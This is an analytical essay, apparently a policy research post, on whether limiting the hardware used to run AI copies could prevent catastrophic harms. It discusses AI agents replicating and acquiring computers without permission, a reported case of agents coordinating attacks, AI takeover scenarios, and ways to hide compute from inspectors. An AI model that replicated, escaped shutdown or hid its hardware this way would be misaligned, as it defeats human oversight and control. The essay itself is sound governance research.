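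The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. A novice may ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer, but a copy that does the whole job avoids both problems. So trials in which people consult a chatbot could underestimate what a copy can contribute to the intellectual part of a project.

People who already know some biology may benefit more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that basic university training helps people ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying uses of its models in biology, all by scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). One request was for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Scientists sometimes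 do such research openly, so the request isn't proof of a weapons programme.

Developers' own assessments show the same gap between planning and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the results of earlier trials. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants.

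Newer assessments aren't necessarily more informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices plan a hypothetical biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. The results weren't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

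Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 measures only what Beam adds to a model that anyone can already download. If each new model were only slightly more helpful than the last, every one could pass a test like this while the total help available kept growing.

Robots might eventually do some of the physical work that a copy cannot. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. This was a single procedure on expensive equipment, and a lone attacker would still need access to the robot and supplies for it.

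### Hacking needs no laboratory

Small actors already use AI agents to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Others involved a lone activist and criminals linked to an extortion group. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

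In one of the criminal cases, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had taken. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a separate analysis of a year of attacks, questions the common assumption that technically sophisticated attackers are the most dangerous.

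Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and there was no comparison group, so it's unclear how well the same people would have done without AI. The harms were also familiar, mainly spying, theft and extortion, and none came close to mass deaths. The cases still support the claim that a few copies can replace a skilled team much more strongly than the biology trials do, because the attackers broke into real organisations.

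The attackers also didn't need any AI hardware of their own, because they used Claude on computers that other companies ran. Some of them used stolen access. For about three weeks, one criminal used a key stolen from a victim. A search for suspicious data centres would have missed all of them. Anthropic caught them because it could see how they were using its models, which it couldn't have done if they had run an open-weight model on a private server.

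Open-weight models used to be much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was far behind the best American ones, but it helped with attacks without refusing.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, three months after K3. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. A version trained with the material left in solved 90.5%. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, while the other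 improvements more than doubled it.

Moonshot published the parameters in November, and nobody can take them back. Anyone who can rent a large enough server can now run a capable hacking model without its developer monitoring how they use it.

### When a copy is better than anyone for hire

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes warns that one or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could cause a pandemic. No terrorist group has ever been able to hire ten scientists of that caliber, so the failures of groups with ordinary experts are only weak evidence against his claim.

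Scientific brilliance doesn't remove physical bottlenecks. Von Neumann was a mathematician, and he might have been bad at growing cells. Even with a perfect plan, somebody has to obtain materials, do the work and wait for the results, and suppliers or neighbours may notice. Aum Shinrikyo's experience and the 2025 laboratory trial both suggest that this practical work is difficult.

If this reply is right, a catastrophe is less likely, but the reply gives little support to premise 3. If the attacker lacks people with hands-on skills, 10,000 copies can't do the physical work any more than ten can. In that case, authorities would do better to watch laboratories and suppliers than to count chips. If the attacker lacks good ideas, a few brilliant copies might be enough. A limit on running capacity helps only if the attacker needs more intellectual work than a few copies can finish in time.

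Unlike these attackers, an AI acting for itself would have no employer to please and might not need to persuade any expert to join it. But it would need people or robots to do physical work, and it would have a practical reason not to destroy the civilisation that supplies its electricity and replacement chips.

Whether that reason holds depends on how much the AI needs to survive without people. Byrnes imagines a server, a solar cell and one remote-controlled robot on an otherwise empty Earth. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, the two build more, and their numbers keep doubling. No robot today can do anything like this. Byrnes accepts that the scenario fails if controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end graphics chips, since the AI would then have to rebuild much of the chip industry before it could replace many human workers.

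## Harms that need many copies

Premise 3, that serious harm takes many copies running at once, is most plausible for harms that involve a huge amount of ordinary work. Ten brilliant copies might design a virus, but they couldn't do the jobs of a whole country's workers. For harms that involve this much work, we can roughly estimate the number of copies (N) required.

### Research, labour and surveillance

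Many copies could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research further. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff in total, not all of them researchers. A copy works 168 hours a week and an employee about 40, so 2,400 human-equivalent copies could work as many hours as all 10,000 employees. At one H100 per copy, the chips would cost $72 million to buy or $7,200 an hour to rent. Those 2,400 H100s are only 2.4 times the 1,000 that authorities could reliably find in the earlier example.

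The copies would need more hardware for their experiments, because some algorithmic advances help mostly in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that one such advance, the transformer, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Copies without a big cluster might never notice such an improvement. Even DeepSeek-V3, trained under export controls, took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final run, or about 1,160 chips for 100 days. But if a brain-like AI can be trained on ten H100s, each experiment would need little hardware, and a hidden research project would be much more practical.

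Replacing workers across an economy takes far more hardware. The United States had about 135 million full-time workers in 2024, and it would take 32 million copies to match their hours. If each copy needs one H100, the copies would draw 22 gigawatts and need more chips than the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, which was about 20 million H100-equivalents. If a copy needs only a tenth of an H100, as Byrnes thinks, the total is about 3 million H100s. Either amount would be hard to hide, and a company that sells the copies' work would have little reason to try.

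In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could still defeat them by outnumbering them and controlling more resources. Outnumbering people would take many more chips than exist. At one H100 per copy, the stock of chips at the end of 2025 could run one AI for every 400 people, or one for every 40 at Byrnes's figure for compute per copy. The argument therefore holds only after years of further chip production, or if the copies think much faster than people.

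Mass surveillance takes less hardware than one would estimate by counting human-equivalent copies. Suppose a government records everything that 100 million people say, and each person says 15,000 words a day, which takes about 100 minutes. Listening to it all at human speed would take 7 million copies working around the clock. But a small language model can read transcripts much faster than people speak. The transcripts come to about 2 trillion tokens a day, and a model with 27 billion parameters could read them on about 3,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The model would miss things that a person would catch, but it could pick out conversations to examine more closely.

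Persuasion is similarly cheap. Talking to each of 100 million voters for half an hour would take 50 million hours, or about 69,000 copies running nonstop for a month. A copy of Kimi K3 costs $0.38 an hour when 64 run on one server, so the whole campaign would cost $19 million, though the voters might not listen or change their minds. Someone who started a year before the election would need a twelfth as many copies at any one time.

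All these harms need many copies if we count human-equivalent ones, but the hardware can still be modest where a weaker model is good enough. The most likely user of mass surveillance is also a government, which is unlikely to enforce a limit on its own capacity to run AI.

### An AI population that can do without people

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems and supporting physical equipment that could keep making more copies indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population might at first grow by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to use robots to mine quartz, make chips, build data centres and power stations, and repair everything it already had.

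Cotra thinks a population of AIs that doesn't need humans could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She debated this forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, and he gave less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20. He pointed to pavement delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't. Humanoid robots also lack hands as good as a human's, and he doubts they will soon be cheap to repair.

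Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on this work because automating it would be profitable. She also thinks that more capable AIs could learn much of it by trial and error.

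Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. The amount of hardware per copy matters because Byrnes's self-building robots could not multiply if each needed 10,000 high-end chips.

Suppose that making one chip takes 100 hours of robot labour (an invented figure), including the mining and the factories behind it. A robot that needs one chip then takes an extra 100 hours to build, but one that needs 10,000 takes an extra million hours, or 114 years of non-stop work by one robot. Such robots would wear out long before they had replaced themselves, so their population would shrink. Running 10,000 H100s also takes 7 megawatts, far more than the single solar cell in Byrnes's story could supply.

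The robots could start with chips that people had left behind. The table shows how much the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could support if the AIs could use all of it.

| H100s per robot | Basis | Robots the existing stock could run | H100s for a million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Byrnes's estimate for one copy | 200 million | 100,000 |
| 1 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 20 million | 1 million |
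| 300 | Metaculus median in January 2023 | 67,000 | 300 million |
| 10,000 | The case in which Byrnes's story fails | 2,000 | 10 billion |

In the first two rows, the existing chips could run enough robots to meet Cotra's requirement, and the AIs would have years to rebuild the chip industry before those chips wore out. In the last two rows, the AIs would have to make hundreds of millions or billions of chips before they had a workforce that large.

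Byrnes points out that one AI might steer several robots if simpler software handled basic movements and left only the tricky decisions to the AI. He says this changes the number of chips only by a constant factor, but that factor could change the outcome. If one AI could steer 100 robots, the worst case would fall to 100 chips per robot. By the same invented figure, making those chips would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, and a durable robot might last that long.

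If running an AI takes a lot of hardware, the AI has a practical reason to keep people alive, but it could still take control of them. Cotra thinks AIs might rule the world while still depending on people for important physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. However, he thinks it would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

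### How a few copies could become many

A limit on running capacity has to account for growth as well as the initial number of copies. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a loop that Google DeepMind and other researchers set out in May 2023. In this loop, an AI earns money, uses it to get more computing power, makes more copies and improves itself. The larger group of copies then earns more. AISI tests parts of this process separately, such as whether an AI can install itself on a new machine or obtain money.

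The earlier example of 240 copies working to pay for more chips is one round of this loop. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses $1 to $10 of computing on a software task that takes a person an hour. Even at $10 a task, an AI that earned $50 for each one could fund a group five times as large with each round of paid work. Competition from other AIs would push prices towards the cost of the computing and slow the growth. But even if the group only doubled each month, ten copies would become about 10,000 in ten months.

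Growth might also depend on the number of copies working together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of AI agents that acquires computers without permission and loses copies as owners or authorities shut them down. The group grows when:

κ × p(N) > μ

Here p(N) is the chance that N copies working together succeed in an attempt to expand, κ is the average number of new copies each existing copy adds if they succeed, and μ is the share of copies lost during each attempt. If the copies work separately, their chance of success doesn't depend on N, so a group of ten and a group of 10,000 either both grow or both shrink. If they cooperate, a larger group can succeed more often, which creates a critical size below which groups die out and above which they keep growing.

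In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 copies succeeds 10% of the time but must succeed 20% of the time to break even. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4% relative to its previous value. The critical size, at which the group breaks even, is then about 463 copies.

That number comes from illustrative inputs, so it doesn't show whether today's agents are close to a real threshold. The formula is more useful for showing how much the rate of shutdowns matters. If authorities shut copies down 50% faster, the break-even chance rises to 30% and the critical size to about 21,000. If they shut copies down twice as fast, the critical size rises to 1.7 million. It rises this sharply because the example assumes that extra copies help only slightly. Faster shutdowns would raise it less if cooperation helped more.

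The model also assumes that each copy faces the same risk of shutdown however large the group becomes, and that the copies never run out of computers to take over. A large group would probably be easier for the authorities to notice. But AI agents have already cooperated in this way, in an incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026. Its agents used a message board on the company's internal systems to share security flaws and coordinate attacks on outside systems. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published tests of groups of agents on hacking-related tasks stop at 16.

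### When growth would become visible

Suppose authorities can reliably find hardware only once it reaches V, and the harm takes N copies that each use c. If the hardware doubles every d days, the time they have to act is:

warning time = d × log₂(N × c / V)

If hardware becomes visible to authorities at 1,000 H100s (V) and each copy runs on one H100, the hardware must double 3.3 times after it becomes visible to run the 10,000 copies that a harm might take. Authorities would have about 100 days to act if it doubled every month and 23 days if it doubled every week. For a harm that takes a million copies, they would have about 300 days and 70 days respectively. They would get no warning if the hardware needed for the harm (N copies × c H100s per copy) were less than V.

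A cloud company may also notice that a customer is using a lot of hardware without knowing what it is for. Renting 1,000 H100s costs about $72,000 a day, which the company can hardly miss, but the customer may look like an ordinary business. Stolen computing could be harder to recognise because it might be spread over thousands of owners, each of whom sees only one slow machine. In that case, V for the whole group might be much higher than 1,000 H100s.

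Authorities have the best chance of preventing harms that need millions of copies, since even a fast-growing group would take a while to reach that size.

### Whether large actors can defend against small ones

One objection to Byrnes was that large actors could keep small ones in check because they would have more and better copies of AI. If so, perhaps there is no need to limit anyone's capacity to run AI.

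Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such a lead might last. As chips and algorithms improve, it costs less to reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model, which they call the performance effect.

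Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The largest developer reaches that level first, a medium-sized company follows later, and eventually an individual can afford to reach it too. By then the largest developer has a better model and has had time to prepare. For instance, it might have used its model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Even if its models stop improving, it can still run more copies, and run them faster, than the others can.

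Pilz and colleagues also explain that the lead could shrink, because smaller developers catch up once extra performance stops being useful. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects something like this for AI in general, because each additional dollar spent on training improves a model less than the one before. Some dangerous abilities may also come from specialised models that took little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3.

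A lead also helps less where attacking is easier than defending. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that an attacker has to find only one of the many weak points a defender must protect. If a country has 10,000 important computer systems and each has a 99.9% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all of them survive is less than 1 in 20,000. If each system's chance rises to 99.999%, the chance that all survive is 90%. AI could plausibly make each system that secure, but checking all of them would take many copies of the AI. A strict universal limit on running capacity would therefore hinder defenders.

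A lead is also no use if powerful actors fail to coordinate on defence or don't try, as Byrnes fears. But *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* mentions OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, a project meant to speed up defensive work in biology. So at least one large developer is trying, though it may not succeed.

Byrnes's other reply, that some attacks depend on the attacker's absolute ability, fits releasing a virus better than it fits hacking. In hacking, the defender's AI works directly against the attacker's, so having more and better copies is a big advantage. A small attacker might then need many copies to get through, which supports premise 3. But if one copy is good enough to help someone make a virus, a million better copies elsewhere don't make the virus any less deadly.

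The defenders' copies could still help by detecting the outbreak early or designing a vaccine. But Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to create. Even if the copies designed a vaccine in a day, factories would still have to make billions of doses while the virus spread.

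## How much running capacity can be seen from outside

The examples so far have assumed that authorities can reliably find anyone who has 1,000 H100s, which looks optimistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the main ways of finding hidden AI hardware and concluded that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, but that the chances drop sharply below that size. The paper could not rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay undiscovered if its owner deliberately hid it.

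So V, the smallest amount of running capacity that authorities can reliably find, is probably at least ten times what the examples assumed. An attacker could then run ten times as many copies before anyone was likely to notice.

### Sixteen chips and a million copies

MIRI's proposed treaty would have inspectors monitor clusters of 16 H100s or more. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what an electric car draws while charging at home. The table shows how many copies 16 H100s could run for the four main values of c, and how many chips a million copies would need. The last column compares that number of chips with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

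| c (FLOP/s) | Copies on 16 H100s | H100s for a million copies | Power for those chips | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 158 | 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 0.5% |
| 10^15 | 16 | 1 million | 700 megawatts | 5% |
| 10^16 | 1 | 10 million | 7 gigawatts | 50% |
| 3 × 10^17 | 0 | 300 million | 210 gigawatts | 15 times the stock |

These figures assume that every chip runs at top speed all the time. At 30% of top speed, the 16 chips would run 47 copies in the first row instead of 158, and a million copies would need about 330,000 chips. Memory could also limit the number of copies. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for 128 separate sets of parameters at Byrnes's 10 gigabytes each, so some of the 158 copies would have to share parameters.

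The power column covers only the chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts when the rest of the servers and the network switches are included, a little over twice what the chips draw alone.

MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and says that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000. How much the small clusters matter depends on c. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which can do the work of 158 people around the clock if Byrnes is right, but can't run even one copy at human speed if the 2023 forecasters were right.

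A million copies are much harder to hide, even at Byrnes's figure. They would need a data centre about half the size of Google's in Omaha, Nebraska, which Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates at 199,000 H100-equivalents. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, they would fill one of the largest AI data centres of 2026.

### Sales records and missing chips

Installing chips takes time, so not all of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were.

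Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other work.

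Together the five leading companies used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the stock if 16 million were in operation. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos, generate images or do research in biology. Watching only the five would therefore miss more than half of the world's running capacity.

Sales records cover more of this capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (probably also H100-equivalents, judging by the total) to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

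A million missing chips, or 5% of the stock, could run 10 million copies at Byrnes's figure or a million at Carlsmith's. Most of these chips are probably scattered among ordinary businesses, so a million is only a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. But if a harm takes 10,000 copies, an attacker would need only 1,000 H100s at Byrnes's figure, or 0.005% of the stock. To rule that out, records would have to account for 99.995% of all chips. At 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s per copy, the same 10,000 copies would take 3 million H100s, or 15% of the stock, which is too many to go missing unnoticed.

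New chips are easier to track than old ones because TSMC makes nearly all of them and only three firms make the fast memory they use. Inspectors could in principle register each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. This would work as well for 16 chips as for 16,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on this kind of tracking instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can link many small sites and use them as one.

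Once chips have left the factory, authorities have to rely on customs and financial records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for countries that import far more chips than their declared data centres need. It also describes ways around these checks, such as buying through shell companies, using older chips or making chips domestically. A surge of 100,000 chips would stand out in customs data, but two servers might cross a border as ordinary office equipment.

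None of these counts include gaming cards. The 130,000 RTX 4090s that Byrnes mentioned were sold in roughly the card's first three months. If sales continued at that rate for the two years or so that Nvidia made it, people would now own about a million. This extrapolation is crude and leaves out all newer cards. To run 10,000 copies, an attacker would need 1% of those million cards if each card ran one copy, or 12% if each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s. The cards are in homes, and running a copy on one uses about as much electricity as playing a demanding game.

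### Electricity, heat and satellite images

Epoch AI finds large data centres by combining news reports, building permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that set these buildings apart from warehouses and factories: rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

The cooling equipment can also be used to estimate a site's size. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used this to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the capacity in a permit.

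By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database mostly includes large sites, and Epoch AI warns that many smaller ones, under 100 megawatts, could add up to a lot of capacity. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

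A small research group produced these results mostly from public sources, and an intelligence agency could probably do better. The bigger difficulty is that a small site looks like everything else. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, except the last row, which extends it to 16 chips. It uses their figure of about 1 kilowatt per H100 for the whole site, which is lower than Teague and colleagues' 1.5 kilowatts.

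| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling, seen from above | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, and some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |
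| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing unusual | Almost any office or workshop |

The threshold of 10,000 H100s is based largely on one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that finds data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

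Thermal images help somewhat. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips never stop. SatVu, a satellite company, told DataCentreNews UK that its thermal images show details down to 3.5 metres and that a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. But even a perfect thermal image won't show whether the chips are running AI.

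Electricity records also show this steadiness. Most buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's use barely changes. Utilities and police have found cryptocurrency miners through their power use, but a supermarket full of freezers also has a steady load. The utility may also refuse to share its records if its own government is hiding the site. An owner can avoid being detected this way by generating power on site or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, by putting the data centre inside a power station.

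Teague and colleagues found that satellites would probably miss the heat from a large underwater data centre unless it was in shallow, calm water. Building one would be much more conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and making the data centre's sealed steel capsules requires similar skills. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and anyone can track them by radio. Teague and colleagues think a hidden data centre would more likely be underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building.

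### Cloud accounts, inspections and informants

A cloud company can see even a very small amount of running capacity, but it usually doesn't know what the capacity is used for. Renting 16 H100s costs about $48 an hour, which is an ordinary expense for a start-up.

Identity checks work best on customers who book thousands of chips for months to train models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that inference is harder to check because it arrives as huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other programs. One person can also spread requests over many accounts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another country to avoid checks tied to location.

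Cloud companies could look more closely at what their customers run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that monitoring all computing would be more intrusive than monitoring for large training runs, because it requires learning what the computing is for. Closer monitoring by cloud companies also wouldn't help with attackers who own their chips. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

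Inspectors can count chips, check their serial numbers and read their activity logs, but they would need good tips about which data centres to visit. Wasil and colleagues cite New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 inspections a year. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 100 kilowatts, and visiting 10,000 of them at that rate would take more than 500 years.

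Owners can also hide small amounts of inference inside declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes sensors that would measure a data centre's power use and compare it with the work its owner reports. Such measurements have a margin of error. If inspectors can account for 99% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the other 1% is equivalent to 1,000 H100s. At Byrnes's figure, that is enough to run 10,000 copies, and satellite images would not reveal them.

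Informants can reveal things that no sensor picks up, and governments could use them without waiting for new technology. Wasil and colleagues point to American securities law, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed wrongdoing at the bank Merrill Lynch together received $83 million.

Informants are much more likely to expose secret training than the secret running of a finished model. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 529 people has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. If only five people are needed to run copies of a finished model, the chance of a report falls to about 5%. Baker and colleagues accept that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are unlikely to be reliable against small deployments, because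 so few people are involved. AI may also do more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to report anything.

### Why running is harder to see than training

Wasil and colleagues' 2024 survey covered unauthorised training and data centres but left detecting inference to future work. Baker and colleagues covered both training and inference a year later, but only for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Both limits are understandable because most of the signals that expose a training run are weak or absent when someone runs a finished model.

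Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. Suppose two sites train the complaints model, which has 100 billion parameters, and send each other a two-byte correction for every parameter after each round. Each site would have to send 200 gigabytes per round, which would take more than four hours over a 100-megabit internet connection. This is why developers put thousands of chips in one building. Once the model is trained, a copy that writes 100 tokens a second sends out less than a kilobyte per second, and it may not need to exchange data with other copies at all.

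An attacker could hide the hardware by splitting it up. In one building, 10,000 H100s draw at least 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that a satellite can pick out. If the same chips were in 625 groups of 16, each group would look like an ordinary small business. Each copy of the AI would run as well as before, as long as it fits on 16 chips.

Running a model also tolerates breakdowns better than training one does. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. They doubt anyone would train a leading model underwater, mainly because technicians have to keep replacing parts and cleaning connectors during such a run. When a chip running a finished model fails, only the copies on its server stop. Microsoft left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years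 without repairs, and fewer than 1% failed. Those servers had no graphics chips, but the result suggests that a sealed site would suit running models much better than training them.

Older chips are also more useful for running AI than for training it. In training, fast chips often have to wait for slow ones before the next round can start. Separate copies of a trained model don't have to wait for each other, so an attacker can collect whatever hardware is available, including chips sold long before anyone kept a register.

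Training is becoming harder to detect from outside as developers learn to train over slower connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found that developers could link hardware that falls below every proposed monitoring threshold and train models above every existing or proposed limit on training. It would take less than $2 million of unmonitored hardware to break the limit in MIRI's treaty, $31 million to pass the EU's threshold, and $3.8 billion to exceed California's. The paper concludes that chip registers, informants, surprise inspections and intelligence work could together make such projects detectable again. An attacker who only has to run a model doesn't need to link hardware in this way, which leaves investigators less to find.

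Spreading out has drawbacks. Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker with groups that small would have to compress the model further or use a weaker one. A brain-like AI that needed 100 terabytes would be far harder to scatter. Someone also has to rent 625 places, pay the bills and fix the machines, and each extra helper is a possible informant. Baker and colleagues expect very scattered networks to involve many accomplices for this reason. An AI that took over other people's computers could avoid paying rent and recruiting accomplices.

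### Traces left by customers

An AI service with many users can't stay secret, wherever its chips are. It has to advertise, take payments and answer complaints, and its customers talk about it. If a company sold the work of a million unregistered copies, investigators could buy some of it and test it.

Some of the harms that need many copies can also be seen from outside. A campaign that talks to 100 million voters for half an hour each is visible to all of them, though they may not realise they are talking to an AI. Copies that do paid work to fund their own growth have to find clients and receive money, so banks and employers might notice something odd before anyone found the hardware.

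AI can be used for research and surveillance without any customers. Matching the working hours of everyone at the leading AI companies would take about 2,400 AI copies. At one H100 each, they would draw between 2.4 and 3.6 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably detect, and only the people running them would need to know about them. Baker and colleagues also mention disinformation farms and cyberattacks as large uses of AI that a check of public products would miss. Investigators might still infer large-scale AI use from a sudden scientific or military advance, but by then the owner could already have gained the advantage or done the damage.

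## Rules and technical checks aimed at running capacity

Finding a cluster of chips does authorities little good unless they can make its owner register it, cut off its supply or control what it does. The table lists five ways to do this. As before, N is the number of copies it takes to cause a harm, and c is the hardware each copy needs.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What authorities check | What it assumes |
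|---|---|---|---|
| Registering clusters | Owners of hardware | How many chips are at each site | N × c is above the registration limit |
| Cloud identity checks | Cloud companies | Who rents the chips, and why | The attacker has to rent, and N × c stands out among ordinary orders |
| Export controls | Chip sellers and buyers | Which companies and countries get chips | N × c is more than a country owns, makes or can smuggle in |
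| Location checks | Chip makers and owners | Whether a chip is where its owner says | c is too high for gaming cards |
| Workload verification | Operators of declared data centres | What the chips compute | N × c is too large to run anywhere else |

Only export controls operate on a large scale today, and the United States aims them mainly at training.

### Registering clusters and checking cloud customers

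President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, came close to a rule on running capacity because it required owners to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it covered only clusters whose chips also had links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Separate copies of a model can run without such links, although training needs them. A cluster just below the 10^20 threshold would also have escaped the reporting rule, though it could have run about a million copies at Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s each, or about 330 at 3 × 10^17.

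The same order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari describes a fuller version, in which the company also finds out who really owns the customer and what the chips are for. The company then counts the chip-hours each customer uses and raises a warning when a customer nears a set limit, without reading the customer's data.

Counting chip-hours works for running models as well as for training them. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month uses 720,000 chip-hours, which is easy to notice. A customer who splits the order among ten companies uses only 72,000 at each, so the companies would have to compare records. They would also have to guess what the chips are being used for. In tests on cooperative clouds, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against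 customers who disguise their work. A check for training would also miss a customer who only runs a finished model, even 10,000 copies of it.

### Export controls on chips that suit inference

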